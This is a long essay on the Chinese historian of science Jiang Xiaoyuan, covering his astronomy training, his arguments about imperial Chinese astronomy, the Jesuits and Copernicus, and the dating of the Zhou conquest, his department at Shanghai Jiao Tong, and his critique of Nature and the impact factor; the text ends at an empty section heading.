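# Jiang Xiaoyuan: career as a historian of astronomy and path to writing about artificial intelligence

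## How did a student of astrophysics become a historian of Chinese astronomy?

Jiang Xiaoyuan (江晓原) is a Chinese historian of science who first studied the astronomy of imperial China, including its calendars. Jiang later led work in the history of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and became known to general readers as a critic of science and technology. Jiang has also publicly warned about artificial intelligence.

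Jiang, who trained in astrophysics, came to artificial intelligence by reading science fiction and studying institutions. In an interview with the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper in English), Jiang described a project with a colleague, Mu Yunqiu, that treated science fiction as material for the history of science. They then turned to the journal *Nature* because they noticed it was oddly close to the genre. In 1999 *Nature* opened a column of very short science fiction stories, with artificial intelligence among the usual themes.

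The biographical notes that accompany Jiang's books and articles list a degree in astrophysics from Nanjing University in 1982 and a doctorate in the history of astronomy in 1988 from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organisation, supervised by the historian Xi Zezong. They then list a research post at the Academy's Shanghai Astronomical Observatory, which ended with the move to Shanghai Jiao Tong in 1999. Authors and publishers usually write such notes, and later notes copy earlier ones, so even twenty of them should count as one source. Parts of this outline have stronger support.

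### From Nanjing to the history of astronomy

Nanjing was a natural choice for anyone who wanted to study stars. Its astronomy department dates from 1952, and *南京空间与天体物理小组*, a University of Hong Kong page about the Nanjing astrophysics group, describes it as having the longest history and best reputation in the country. That seems to be the department's own assessment, but it had few competitors. The astronomer Wang Shouguan's *中国天文学在前进* ("Chinese astronomy moves forward"), a survey of the profession as it stood in 1982, lists only four universities with units for astronomy teaching and research.

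The biographical notes are the only source for Jiang's own degree there, though a paper from twenty years later shows a trace of such an education. In *耶穌會上與哥白尼學說在華的傳播*, a paper on the Jesuits and Copernican theory in China, Jiang (2002) cites a textbook to support the view that the basic method of astronomy has hardly changed since Hipparchus, the Greek astronomer of the second century BC. The textbook, by the French astronomer André Danjon, covers spherical astronomy and celestial mechanics and appeared in Chinese translation in 1980. Someone who took an astronomy degree in China around that time might well keep it to hand, though few historians do.

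Wang's inventory lists five observatories, four smaller stations, a centre for building instruments, a planetarium, and one unit for the history of astronomy, which was inside the Academy's Institute for the History of Natural Sciences. A graduate who wanted to make a living in the history of astronomy had more or less one place to go, and Xi Zezong had helped to build that unit.

Xi had become a historian of astronomy by accident. According to the 2017 科技日报 newspaper profile *席泽宗的遗憾与幸运*, Xi wanted to work at Purple Mountain Observatory in Nanjing after university, but the personnel office assigned Xi to an editing job at the Academy. There Xi met Zhu Kezhen, the Academy's vice-president, who took an interest in Xi's scholarship. Xi went on to help draft the history of science section of the state's twelve-year science plan for 1956 to 1967, and to set up the Institute.

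Xi made his name with a catalogue of ancient novae. Chinese court astronomers recorded "guest stars", points of light that appeared where none had been before and later faded. Some were comets, but others were exploding stars, and for those the old records provide details that modern telescopes can't, such as the date of the explosion and how long the light stayed visible. The guest star of 1054, for example, was the explosion that left the Crab Nebula. A cataloguer has to search the records, exclude the comets as far as possible, and list the rest so that astrophysicists can compare them with objects in the sky today.

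Astrophysicists of the time received the catalogue well, according to the citation that the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported when an asteroid was named after Xi. The Academy's announcement dates the catalogue to 1995, surely a misprint for 1955, since 科技日报 in 2017 dated it to about sixty years earlier.

### Computing the sky and reading the texts

Work of this kind needs two skills that universities seldom teach together. To study a solar eclipse reported in a chronicle, for example, the historian has to convert a year of some ruler's reign, a lunar month, and a day in a repeating cycle of sixty into a day on a modern count. The historian also has to calculate where the Sun and Moon stood on that day and where on Earth the shadow fell. The calculation has to allow for the slow lengthening of the day, because over two thousand years the drift adds up to hours, enough to put the shadow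 over a different part of the world.

Computation can show whether an eclipse's shadow crossed the place where the chronicler lived, but if it did not, the computation can't explain why the chronicle records an eclipse. A copyist may have miswritten one character of the date, court astronomers may have entered a forecast that never came true, or somebody may have invented the eclipse afterwards as a judgment on a bad emperor. To choose among these explanations, a historian has to know the text, its editions and its author's motives.

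Astronomers in imperial China tested their own work in a similar way. Wu Hui (2004) writes in *拉着滚动条读历史*, a review of a history of Purple Mountain Observatory by Jiang and Wu Yan, that a calendar was judged by how well it matched observation. ("Calendar" here means the whole system for predicting the Sun, Moon and planets.) In 1629, officials of the imperial astronomical bureau using traditional methods again predicted a solar eclipse incorrectly.

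The official history of the Ming dynasty records eight contests between 1629 and 1643 in which advocates of Chinese and Western methods published rival forecasts of an eclipse or a planet's position, which were then tested by observation. Jiang examined each record and found that the Western forecast was more accurate in all eight. Chinese astronomers used algebraic formulas that approximated celestial motions, while Europeans built geometric models out of circles. A historian has to understand both methods to explain why one forecast was better than another.

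An astronomer who turns to history also has to stop judging old theories by how close they came to the truth. Much bad history of science consists of such judgments. Astronomers today can rank the theories this way because they know how the solar system is arranged, but in 1630 the arrangement was still in dispute. Jiang therefore asks which tests people of the time could apply. The one that Chinese and European astronomers both accepted was whether forecasts matched observations.

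The texts are also easy to misread. David Pankenier, a professor of Chinese at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, works from inscriptions and archaeological finds as well as the classics, and finds no clear distinction between astronomy and astrology in ancient China. A planet's position may have been recorded because someone at court thought it meant trouble for the ruler. A physicist who removes the omens to get at the data loses the reason the data were recorded, and perhaps the best clue to whether they were recorded honestly.

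Historians of science distinguish internal history, the study of observations, methods and theories, from external history, which covers what the work was for, who paid for it and who used it. Xi's catalogue is mostly internal history, and is arguably as much a contribution to astrophysics as to history. Jiang wrote both kinds. The English edition of his book *Chinese Astrology and Astronomy* is subtitled *An Outside History*. In it, he starts with the needs that led the ancient Chinese to take up astronomy, then turns to the phenomena they observed and the cosmologies they believed in.

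### The thesis, and the claim to be first

The doctorate is the best-documented step in Jiang's training. A footnote in Jiang's 2002 article cites the doctoral thesis, dated Beijing, May 1988, on the spread and influence of Western astronomy in China around the fall of the Ming dynasty in the seventeenth century. The footnote is Jiang's own account, but it gives a title, month, city and page number that a librarian can check. It doesn't name the supervisor or the institution. Beijing is consistent with the Institute for the History of Natural Sciences, and the topic with Xi's field, but only the biographical notes directly support Xi as supervisor.

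The page that Jiang cites gives an example of his work. Between 1629 and 1634, Jesuit missionaries helped to compile the *Chongzhen lishu*, a Chinese compendium of mostly European astronomy, for the Ming court. Jiang found that it contained translations of eleven chapters of Copernicus's *De revolutionibus* and 17 of the 27 observations in that book that Copernicus had made himself. Finding this meant comparing more than a hundred volumes of seventeenth-century technical Chinese with a European treatise, and recognising planetary observations after the names and the calendar had changed. That requires knowledge of both classical Chinese and astronomy.

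According to the biographical notes, Jiang's doctorate was China's first in the history of astronomy, but the notes include no evidence for this.

The claim is plausible. China set up its present system of academic degrees only at the start of the 1980s, so a thesis from 1988 is early in any subject, and in a field with a single specialist unit there can't have been many rivals. Han Qi, a historian of mathematics, took a doctorate at the Institute for the History of Natural Sciences in 1991 with a thesis on Western mathematics in the reign of the Kangxi emperor, according to 山西大学's *韩琦* (2016), a staff page at Shanxi University. That thesis is close to Jiang's topic and came three years later, but because it is on the history of mathematics, it offers little evidence either way.

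Another student could still have finished in 1986 or 1987 without publicizing it. The Academy's register of degrees would settle the matter. Without it, "among the first" seems safe, while "the first" remains a claim in an author's biography. That claim is also only about the history of astronomy, so it doesn't establish who took China's first doctorate in the history of science as a whole.

### A historian at an observatory

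If the biographical notes are right, Jiang wrote his thesis on Jesuit astronomers in China and went to work at the Shanghai Astronomical Observatory. It may seem a strange employer for a historian, because it is a working observatory, strong in astrometry, the precise measurement of positions in the sky. It was formed in 1962 by the merger of two older observatories, at Xujiahui and Sheshan, which later Jesuits had founded.

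Jiang is usually said to have spent fifteen years at the Observatory. Counting back from 1999 puts the start around 1984, four years before the thesis, so Jiang would have held the post while still a doctoral student. That is possible, but the notes include no explanation for the overlap.

Jiang told 澎湃新闻 that *Nature* began to market itself heavily in China in the 1990s, sending out free copies and Chinese summaries of each issue. Jiang received copies while "only" an associate research fellow. Jiang did not name the employer, but associate research fellow is a standard rank at the Academy's institutes, while a university would more often have an associate professor. The title is therefore slight evidence that Jiang worked at an Academy observatory rather than a university at the time.

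The career of a younger colleague is stronger evidence, at least for the Observatory's side. According to *Author Biographies*, a page from the publisher MDPI, Niu Weixing studied astronomy at Nanjing from 1986 to 1990, spent the next six years on postgraduate work in the history of astronomy at the Shanghai Observatory, took a doctorate, and joined Shanghai Jiao Tong in 1999. The notes place Jiang at the same three institutions, though he took his doctorate in Beijing. Someone at the Observatory must have been able to teach the history of astronomy by 1990. That person was not necessarily Jiang, but it no longer seems odd that the Observatory had a historian on its staff.

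Jiang had turned from astrophysics to history by 1986, two years before the doctorate. The footnotes of Jiang's 2002 paper list an article from that year on Wang Xishan, the seventeenth-century astronomer who tried to rescue the traditional Chinese methods. The publications don't explain why Jiang changed fields, but they do show a change in readership. In 1987 Jiang wrote about the crystal spheres of Aristotle's universe for *天文学报*, a journal for professional astronomers. Two years later an article on the system of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe appeared in *自然辩证法通讯*, which serves philosophers and historians of science. In 1992, while still at the Observatory by the usual account, Jiang published *Tianxue Zhenyuan* (天学真原), a book about why Chinese rulers had wanted astronomers.

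## What did Jiang argue about astronomy in Chinese history?

In *Tianxue Zhenyuan*, Jiang argued that the officials who watched the sky for Chinese emperors were practicing what he called *tianxue* (天学), the study of the heavens, and not an early form of natural science. *Tianxue* combined sky-watching, calendar-making and omen-reading to serve the ruler.

A separate word is useful because the old term *tianwen* looks as if it means astronomy. It is the first part of *tianwenxue*, the modern Chinese word for astronomy. In *北宋政治变革中的“天文灾异”论说*, a study of omens in Northern Song politics, Sun Xiaochun (2004) explains that *tianwen* mostly meant strange events in the sky, such as eclipses, comets and gatherings of planets, which people took as warnings of trouble on Earth. Sun concludes that it was in practice a kind of astrology. A reader who expects a chapter on *tianwen* to be about astronomy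 is therefore misreading the title.

### Who could study the heavens

Jiang returned to the subject in *Tongtian* (通天, 2024), a 534-page history that the publisher says is the product of more than forty years of research. Like the older book, it covers the law, the uses of *tianxue* at court, and the contents of the calendar.

Dynasty after dynasty banned people from studying the heavens privately or keeping books on the subject. The seventh-century Tang legal code punished this with two years' penal servitude. The ban makes much more sense if people believed that the sky showed whether heaven still supported the dynasty than if the purpose of the work was to tell farmers when to sow. A private stargazer could announce that heaven no longer supported the dynasty, and a rebel would pay well for that. But a state that lives on grain taxes should want every farmer to know when to sow.

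Rulers therefore wanted exclusive access to the observations. Jiang argues that communication with heaven was both a basis and a symbol of the king's right to rule. A ruler could also consult the sky before a military campaign, and officials could cite it to get a minister dismissed. Sun describes an example from the eleventh century, when the chancellor Wang Anshi pushed through a programme of reforms. Conservatives used omens to attack the new policies, and reformers had to argue about omens to defend them.

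The calendar is the hardest part of Jiang's case because it seems practical. Farmers do need to know the season, and the calendar gave them 24 solar terms, points that divide the year according to the Sun's position. But an error of a day or two in a solar term does a farmer no harm, and Chinese astronomers worked for centuries to remove much smaller errors. They also computed eclipses and the motions of five planets, which farmers did not need to know to plant their crops.

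Astrologers, however, needed all of it. Eclipses were among the gravest omens, so the court wanted to predict them, and a planet's meaning depended on its position and the time. The eight forecasting contests of the late Ming fit this account. Jiang lists five on eclipses and three on planetary positions, and none on dates that mattered to farmers.

Jiang concludes from these points that *tianxue* and modern astronomy had quite different functions, and that historians should not treat *tianxue* as an early form of modern astronomy. This contradicted what Chinese readers had learned at school. Chen Shixun gives the standard version in *从我国古代天文学与气象学的发展看儒法斗争*, an article written in the political language of the 1970s. In this version, production determines the growth of science, so astronomy in China, a farming country, began as a calendar for farmers.

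Feng Shi, who studies ancient scripts and the archaeology of astronomy, offers a stronger defense of the farming explanation in *天文起源与文明的诞生* (2025). Feng counts astronomy among the three oldest sciences, with mathematics and mechanics, and says that people who had begun to grow crops watched the sky because they needed to know the right time for each task.

Feng is writing about the origins of Chinese civilisation, which he dates to some eight thousand years ago, while Jiang's legal evidence comes from much later empires, so both could be right. *隱沒於星光後的天文黑暗史*, Ouyang Liang's popular history of Chinese star lore, suggests that people first used the stars to mark the seasons and later came to read them as warnings of disaster. In that case, Jiang's account of the imperial court could still stand, but it would not support a claim about how Chinese astronomy began.

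The fact that Chinese astronomy served astrology also does not show that it was not science. Ptolemy wrote a handbook of astrology and Kepler cast horoscopes, yet Jiang places both in the line that leads to modern astronomy because of their methods. Chinese astronomy should be judged by its methods too. Jiang does argue that these differed from European methods, but that is a separate argument, and laws against private stargazing are not evidence for it.

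Pankenier's finding that ancient China drew no clear line between astronomy and astrology supports Jiang against anyone who wants to discard the omens, but it gives less support to the claim that the work was astrology instead of astronomy. Morgan (2017), a historian of the period from about 221 BC to AD 750, objects more broadly to telling a single story about "Chinese science". His *Astral Sciences in Early Imperial China* opens with the philosopher Mencius, who used astronomy in the fourth century BC as an example of how to reason properly, so at least one important reader admired the subject for its reasoning. Jiang's thesis is safest as a claim about what the court paid for, since the astronomers may also have cared about other things.

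### Did the Jesuits hold back Copernicus?

In his 2002 paper on the Jesuits, Jiang challenged another account that many Chinese readers knew. In the 1980s the historian He Zhaowu blamed the missionaries for China's late acceptance of modern astronomy, and wrote that the resistance to modern science came from Western theologians rather than Chinese scientists. The evidence was that the Jesuits had taught the Tychonic system, Tycho Brahe's model in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a fixed Earth, and not the Copernican system, in which the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun.

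Jiang reduces the charge against the Jesuits in China to a syllogism: Rome hated Copernicus's theory, the Jesuits were Rome's faithful assistants, and therefore they hated the theory and kept it from the Chinese. He replies that they had a good scientific reason to choose Tycho's system.

Which system was best in 1630 depends on the test used. Nobody could yet check which was closest to the truth. Copernicus's system also had less of an advantage in simplicity than popular books suggest. His famous diagram of neat circles around the Sun could not predict anything, and to compute real positions he needed 34 circles, against 79 for Ptolemy. Another test was whether a system could explain new discoveries. In 1610 Galileo reported that Venus has phases like the Moon's, which ruled out Ptolemy's system but could be explained by both Copernicus's and Tycho's.

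On the remaining point, agreement with observation, Jiang gives figures in arcminutes, or sixtieths of a degree. The full Moon is about 30 arcminutes wide. Copernicus told a pupil that he would be content with errors of no more than 10 arcminutes. Tycho's tables for the Sun were accurate to within a third of an arcminute, while earlier tables, including those of Copernicus, were off by 15 to 20 arcminutes. For Mars, Tycho's error in longitude was under two arcminutes. Around 1600, planetary tables based on Copernican theory still had errors of four or five degrees, eight to ten times the width of the full Moon.

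These differences are large, but Tycho's advantage came mostly from much better observations and from numbers fitted to them, rather than from the system itself. If you take the Copernican arrangement and hold the Earth still instead of the Sun, you get Tycho's, and the planets appear in the same places in the sky.

Kepler's *Rudolphine Tables*, published in 1627, are a counterexample in Jiang's own paper. They combined a Sun-centred system with Tycho's observations, and Jiang calls them the best of their time. The Jesuits began their compendium for the Ming court two years later. Tycho's system was more accurate than Copernicus's own tables, as Jiang says, but by then it was no longer more accurate than the best Sun-centred astronomy. Choosing the Tychonic system was still excusable, because a missionary in Beijing might not have had Kepler's tables. The copy that Jiang mentions was sent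 there only in 1646.

Jiang's claims about what the Jesuits wrote are better supported. In their compendium, they named Copernicus as one of four great masters. They also repeated his comparison of the turning Earth to a moving boat, whose passengers think that the trees on the bank are moving, but added that this is not the correct explanation. Jiang found no other sentence against Copernicus in the work. In 1760, three years after Rome lifted its ban, the Jesuit Michel Benoist presented the Qianlong emperor with a world map whose text stated that Copernicus was right. The scholar Ruan Yuan wrote a preface when that text was published in 1799, and attacked the theory for turning everything upside down. Jiang concludes that if anyone obstructed Copernicus's theory in China, it was Ruan Yuan.

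Shi Yunli, a historian of science at the University of Science and Technology of China, has found evidence both for and against Jiang's argument. Shi (2006), in *《天步真原》的神秘序文*, discusses a Chinese work of 1653 by the Polish Jesuit Smogulecki and his student Xue Fengzuo. Its planetary theory is based on Sun-centred tables from the Low Countries, so a Jesuit was passing on Copernican astronomy twenty years after Galileo's trial. But the Chinese text gives no sign that the theory is Sun-centred or that the Earth moves.

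Shi Yunli and Lü Lingfeng (2005), in *从“苟求其故”到但求“无弊”*, ask what Chinese astronomers learned about the causes of celestial motion. They agree that Western methods made calculation far more accurate, but the missionaries moved from crystal spheres to Tycho's system, then to ellipses and a moving Earth, and gave little physical reason for any change. Sometimes the missionaries stressed that the old and new models were mathematically equivalent, so Chinese scholars concluded that models were calculating devices. Ruan Yuan went further and argued that astronomers should describe how the planets move and stop asking why.

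This weakens Jiang's best evidence, Ruan Yuan's rejection of Copernicus. If this account is right, the Jesuits had helped teach Ruan that a new model was just another convenience, soon to be replaced. Shi and Lü also point out that the physics of Kepler, Descartes and Newton was tied to a moving Earth, so it was awkward for missionaries to discuss while the ban lasted. They don't put all the blame on the Jesuits, since most Chinese astronomers worked for a bureau that wanted calendars and eclipse forecasts, and perhaps had little use for physical causes.

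Jiang concluded that the Jesuits' astronomy did China only good and no harm, because it introduced the basic method of modern astronomy: build a model, predict, observe, correct. Shi and Lü answer that Chinese astronomy came to resemble Western astronomy but remained different in spirit. Jiang has refuted the charge of active obstruction, but "no harm" is a much stronger claim, and the lack of discussion of causes counts against it.

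### When did King Wu defeat the Shang?

In other work Jiang used the omens as data. King Wu of Zhou overthrew the Shang dynasty at the battle of Muye, which took place before 841 BC, when agreed Chinese chronology begins. *Zhou conquest of Shang*, an encyclopedia article, reports at least 44 proposed dates for the battle, from 1130 to 1018 BC.

Jiang and Niu Weixing, the younger colleague from the Shanghai Observatory, addressed the problem in *Huitian* (回天, 2000). They are usually credited with the date 9 January 1044 BC. The encyclopedia article gives the same day, based on an alternative reading of a key text. The state-funded Xia-Shang-Zhou Chronology Project, which brought together about two hundred specialists from 1996, chose 1046 BC. In *Astronomical Research on Ancient Chinese History*, Sakka calculated 20 January 1046 BC, which agrees with the project's date.

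Careful people using the same records and good software can reach dates two years apart. The records are few enough to go through to see how this happens.

An inscription on the Li *gui*, a bronze vessel cast soon after the conquest, dates the victory to the morning of a *jiazi* day, the first day in the sixty-day cycle. The inscription doesn't settle which of the two candidate dates is correct, because they are exactly 720 days, or twelve full cycles, apart.

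The Moon's phase does distinguish the two dates, because they are 720 days apart, which is 24 lunar months plus about 11 days. A chapter of the *Book of Documents* called "Wucheng" puts the battle on the fifth day from a phase called *jisiba*, roughly "after the brightness has died". On 9 January 1044 BC the Moon was about four days past new, which fits if *jisiba* means the new moon, as the Han dynasty scholar Liu Xin thought. On 20 January 1046 BC it was about a week past full, which fits if *jisiba* means the period when the Moon is visibly shrinking. Both dates fit the astronomy equally well, and the disagreement is about what *jisiba* meant three thousand years ago.

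Jupiter's recorded position seems to favour 1046 BC over 1044. The *Guoyu*, a later collection of historical speeches, places the planet in a region of the sky called Quail Fire at the time of Wu's campaign. Jupiter was there in January 1046 BC but had moved on by 1044, since it takes about twelve years to go round the sky. *Analysis of astronomical records of King Wu’s Conquest* (2001), a paper that came out of the project, relied mainly on this record, the "Wucheng" dates and the season.

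But the Li *gui* may also record Jupiter's position. Du Yong (2023), in *周人何以“克昏夙有商”*, reports that some scholars take two characters of the inscription to mean that Jupiter was in its proper place, and others that it was at its highest point in the sky. The second reading fits 1044 better than 1046, because in 1044 Jupiter was due south at around five in the morning, shortly before the battle, while in January 1046 it was due south near midnight.

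Both years may even be correct. Sima Qian, the Han dynasty historian, wrote that King Wu marched to the Yellow River, turned back, and returned two years later to win. The Quail Fire record could refer to the first march.

The project also had evidence that Jiang and Niu could not get from astronomy. According to a 2022 report by 韩寒 (Han Han) in the newspaper 光明日报, the project used radiocarbon dates from the old Zhou capital to place the conquest between 1060 and 1000 BC, then used astronomical calculation to narrow the candidates to 1046, 1044 and 1027. These included the year credited to Jiang and Niu. The project preferred 1046 because it matched more of the written descriptions and fitted better with a calendar reconstructed from dated bronzes.

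That last reason for choosing 1046 over 1044 is now weaker. Shaughnessy (2024), in *The Xia Shang Zhou Duandai Gongcheng Baogao 夏商周斷代工程報告 and Its Chronology*, reviews the project's final report and calls its chronology of the Western Zhou kings "fundamentally flawed". In 2003 farmers in Shaanxi dug up bronzes with full dates from the reign of a later king, and the dates did not fit the chronology. The report's compilers changed the day on one of them from the 52nd of the cycle to the 2nd and described this as a temporary measure, although, as Shaughnessy notes, the report is final. None of this shows that 1046 is wrong, since the bronzes are more than two centuries younger than the battle, but 1044 remains a serious candidate.

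Forged records can also make dating events this way unreliable, and *Tongtian* has a section on forgery. Ouyang mentions a gathering of five planets that was supposedly a good omen for the founding of the Han dynasty, and says somebody later tampered with the year.

### The other historical books

*Tianxue Waishi* (天学外史, 1999) continues the argument of *Tianxue Zhenyuan* and is the source of the English *Outside History*. *历史上的星占学* ("Astrology in history", 1995) extends the subject beyond China. Jiang's 2004 history of Purple Mountain Observatory, written with Wu Yan, moves to the twentieth century and covers the observatory's founding, its eclipse expeditions and its wartime retreat to Yunnan. Wu Hui reviewed it favourably, but was a doctoral student in Jiang's department at the time. One detail in the review fits Jiang's thesis very well. In 1927 China had three rival governments, and the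 newest, in Nanjing, had the weakest claim to legitimacy. It hastily set up a committee to issue a national calendar, and the astronomer in charge, Gao Lu, later led the building of the observatory.

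## What did Jiang build at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and in print?

Jiang moved to Shanghai Jiao Tong two years after the history of science nearly disappeared from Chinese graduate education. Chinese universities can award higher degrees only in subjects listed in a state catalogue, and only with approval from the State Council's degree committee. In July 1996 the committee circulated a draft catalogue that omitted most of the history of science, as Zhai Shuting (2011) recounts in *我国科学技术史一级学科的确立过程*, a history of how the discipline got its present status.

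The old catalogue listed the history of natural science and the history of technology as separate "first-level" disciplines, the same rank as physics and mathematics. The draft abolished both and moved their specialities to the "corresponding" disciplines. The history of physics, for example, would move to physics, but the physics entry had no place for it. Historians of medicine would move to a heading that did not exist. The historians had little say because neither discipline had an appraisal group, the panel of specialists that represents a subject before the committee.

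Xi Zezong and others signed a letter warning of disaster, but the committee did not change its mind. In June 1997 Wang Yusheng, deputy director of the Institute for the History of Natural Sciences, burst into the committee's meeting with another letter, signed by several academicians, and pleaded the case. Surprisingly, this persuaded the committee, which created a single first-level discipline, the history of science and technology. In three rounds of approvals between 2000 and 2006, it licensed three new doctoral programmes and fourteen master's programmes.

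Zhai's tables also support the claim that Jiang earned China's first doctorate in the history of astronomy, making it much more likely but not certain. The committee rejected the Institute's first application to award that degree in 1981 because the proposed supervisor worked elsewhere. It approved a second in January 1984, with Xi as the only supervisor, and licensed nobody else for it before the 1997 reform. So anyone who earned the doctorate before Jiang was almost certainly another of Xi's students, who finished within about four years of that approval.

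### The department

Shanghai Jiao Tong set up its Department of History and Philosophy of Science with the Institute in 1999. According to the biographical notes, Jiang was its first head, and it was the first department of its kind in China.

The main rival is the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei, which dates its Division of the History of Science to 1980 and its present department, which added laboratory archaeology, to 1999. Jiang's department opened the same year, so it may be "the first university unit in China with 'department' in its name," but only by months. That is a much smaller achievement than it sounds, because Shanghai Jiao Tong was not the first to teach the subject. The Hefei university gained the right to award doctorates in the history of physics in 1981, while Shanghai Jiao Tong could not award even a master's degree in the history of science and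 technology until December 2000.

According to Zhai, Shanghai Jiao Tong used its own authority to create a history of physics speciality within its physics programme. Jiang's department relied on that programme to train doctoral students, a few years after historians had fought to avoid being dispersed among the sciences.

One of those students, Guan Yuzhen, arrived in 2007 with an engineering degree and studied for three years, the last as a visiting student at Brown University, according to a CV on the website of 上海交通大学 (Shanghai Jiao Tong University). Guan's publications from those years include an article on ideas about solar eclipses in the *Zuozhuan*, an ancient chronicle, and a new reading of a treatise on measuring shadows by the eleventh-century scholar Shen Kuo. Guan also wrote about social influences on the growth of science. This work combines internal and external history, as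 Jiang's did, and gives some idea of the training, though one student's publications may not be representative.

The department later became the Institute for the History of Science and Scientific Culture (科学史与科学文化研究院). Jiang was its dean in February 2017 and also chaired Shanghai's society for the history of science and technology, according to the newspaper 文汇报 (2017), which printed one of his lectures under the title *江晓原：我们不能再跪拜影响因子了！* ("We can't go on kneeling to the impact factor!"). It is unclear whether he is still dean, but someone who took a first degree in 1982 would normally have retired from such a post by now.

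Other leading universities took much longer to set up departments of the history of science. Tsinghua University's *About Us* dates its department to May 2017, and Poo (2019), in *Culture and history of Chinese science*, welcomed a new one at Peking University. Shanghai Jiao Tong also has a separate Department of History, founded in 2003, which has recently begun to build up the history of science, according to its *About the Department*.

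### Columns, dialogues and the criticism of scientism

Jiang reached general readers through the press. In 2002 he and Liu Bing, who teaches the history and philosophy of science at Tsinghua, began a dialogue column in the book weekly 文汇读书周报. They called it *南腔北调*, an idiom for a mixed accent, which suited a conversation between Shanghai and Beijing. Peking University Press published a collection of the columns in 2007. Jiang also wrote a column for 新发现, the Chinese edition of the French magazine *Science & Vie*, and turned it into the book *科学外史* ("An external history of science", 2013). He edited the series *我们的科学文化* ("Our scientific culture") with Liu and was general editor of *中国科学技术通史*, a five-volume history of Chinese science and technology.

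Much of this writing attacks scientism, the belief that science is always good and can answer every important question. Jiang usually breaks it into three claims: that science is the same as correctness, that it can solve every problem, and that it is the highest form of knowledge.

Jiang draws his argument against the first claim from the history of astronomy. Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre of the universe and Copernicus put the Sun there, and both were wrong. If only correct theories count as science, neither man was a scientist, and neither are most scientists today, since their successors will presumably correct them too. Jiang concludes that "scientific" describes how people reach a theory, not whether it is true.

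That seems right, but a defender of science can accept all of it. Few scientists think current theories are beyond correction. Scientists claim that their methods find mistakes better than the alternatives do, and Jiang's own account of the Jesuits supports this claim. European forecasts were more accurate than Chinese ones because European astronomers kept testing and changing their models. The argument is stronger against officials and journalists who use "scientific" to end a discussion.

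Jiang's opponents objected on the basis of China's situation. Gong Yuzhi, a Marxist philosopher of science, wrote in 2004 that modern science has no original sin, and that this was the wrong time to make "anti-scientism" a fashion in China. On this view, a country still trying to modernise needs more of the scientific spirit. Jiang could reply that respect for science was already common there. His example of too much respect was the way Chinese universities treated a British magazine.

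### The case against *Nature*

By Jiang's account in 文汇报, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and some universities had, about ten years earlier, paid researchers 250,000 to 300,000 yuan for a paper in *Nature*. He and Mu Yunqiu were reading the journal's stories for their science fiction project, with no plan to attack it, when they came across articles promoting the impact factor, a journal's average number of recent citations per article. From 2013 they published a series of papers on *Nature*, mostly in their own university's journal, and collected some of the work in a book, *Nature杂志与科幻百年* ("*Nature* and a century of science fiction"). They also had stories from the journal translated for an anthology.

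Jiang told 澎湃新闻 that the first two papers were meant as a warm-up. They show how much of *Nature* is not research, with fiction as the extreme case. The journal printed few research papers in its early decades. It added many more from the 1940s, and in the 1960s a single issue could hold more than sixty. Then the number fell. When Jiang gave the interview, the journal had eighteen sections, and he counted two that carried research papers. In the lecture he counted three. He calls such journals "amphibious" because they belong to both the academic and the popular world.

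Mu's best evidence that scientists once saw *Nature* as popular reading is the career of the novelist H. G. Wells. Mu counted 26 signed pieces by Wells in the journal, 36 reviews of his books and 17 other articles connected with him. Wells badly wanted to join the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, and even took a doctorate after turning seventy, but the Society never elected him. Jiang infers that publishing in *Nature* at the time did nothing for a person's scientific standing.

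This doesn't follow, because Wells was not publishing the kind of research that the Society rewarded. James Chadwick, who did publish such research, announced the likely discovery of the neutron in *Nature* in 1932 and won a Nobel Prize for it three years later. The journal already published both research reports and book reviews, and scientists of the day could presumably tell them apart.

Jiang's complaint about how *Nature* chooses papers has a similar gap. He says a proper academic journal has an editorial board and anonymous reviewers, who together decide what to print. Philip Campbell, then editor of *Nature*, told a Chinese website in 2014 that the journal had never had a board and that its own editors made the final choice. Jiang is right about this, and many Chinese readers probably didn't know it. But he also says that *Nature* has no anonymous peer review, although Campbell mentions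 peer reviewers in the passage Jiang quotes. Jiang's evidence is that *Nature* began to offer double-blind review only in 2015. Double-blind review hides the author's name from the reviewer as well as the reviewer's from the author, so its late introduction does not mean that reviewers had previously signed their reports.

### How the impact factor works

The argument about the impact factor is stronger. A journal's impact factor for 2016 is the number of citations made that year to anything it published in 2014 and 2015, divided by the number of "citable items" it published in those two years. Citable items are mostly research papers. News, editorials, letters and stories do not count in the denominator, but citations to them still count in the numerator. Jiang says that Chinese scientists, librarians and journalists generally mistakenly assumed that the denominator included everything.

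Suppose a journal prints 1,000 research papers and 1,000 news items over two years. The next year, the papers are cited 30,000 times and the news items 2,000 times. The impact factor is 32,000 divided by 1,000, or 32. Counting only the papers and their citations would give 30, so the news adds 2. If the news items counted in the denominator too, the impact factor would drop to 16. It therefore depends heavily on who decides which items are citable.

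Journals bargain over this. Jiang cites one that calculated its own impact factor as 11, while the company that publishes the rankings calculated 3. The two sides settled on 8. 文汇报 garbles the journal's name, but the figures match those of *PLoS Medicine*, whose editors wrote in 2006 about their negotiations and complained that the company would not disclose its method of choosing. According to Jiang, *The Lancet* objected to its denominator after its impact factor fell in 1999, and got it corrected. It then cut its research items from 821 in 2000 to 271 in 2014, and its impact factor rose.

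Jiang treats such cuts as a way to game the impact factor, because fewer papers mean a smaller denominator. But a journal that drops papers also loses their citations. If the imaginary journal above drops half of its papers at random, its impact factor rises only from 32 to 34. To gain much more, it has to drop the papers that few people would have cited. That can make a large difference, since about a quarter of the papers in *Nature* supply more than 60 per cent of its impact factor. An editor who rejects the weaker papers may be gaming the ranking or just doing the job, and the impact factor doesn't show which.

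Cuts in the number of research papers also can't explain most of the rise in *Nature*'s impact factor, which went from about 4 in 1974, when the journal ranked 38th, to about 38 in the 2016 figures, when it ranked ninth. Jiang told 文汇报 that *Nature* had halved its number of research papers since 1975, but told 澎湃新闻 that the number had fallen from about 1,000 a year to just over 800. The impact factor divides citations by papers, so even halving the papers would only double it if citations stayed the same. The rest of the ninefold rise has to come from more citations, or from a change that Jiang says Garfield made to the formula.

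Eugene Garfield founded the company behind the rankings and renamed it the Institute for Scientific Information in 1960. Jiang stresses that it was a private business, though its name suggests a public body, and that it has since changed owners three times. Garfield promoted the impact factor in *Nature* and *Science*, and both journals moved up the ranking after he changed the formula. Jiang concludes that *Nature* and the company had a tacit understanding. Both gained, but shared interests would produce the same pattern without an understanding, and Jiang offers no letter, contract or witness as evidence of one.

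### What critics made of it

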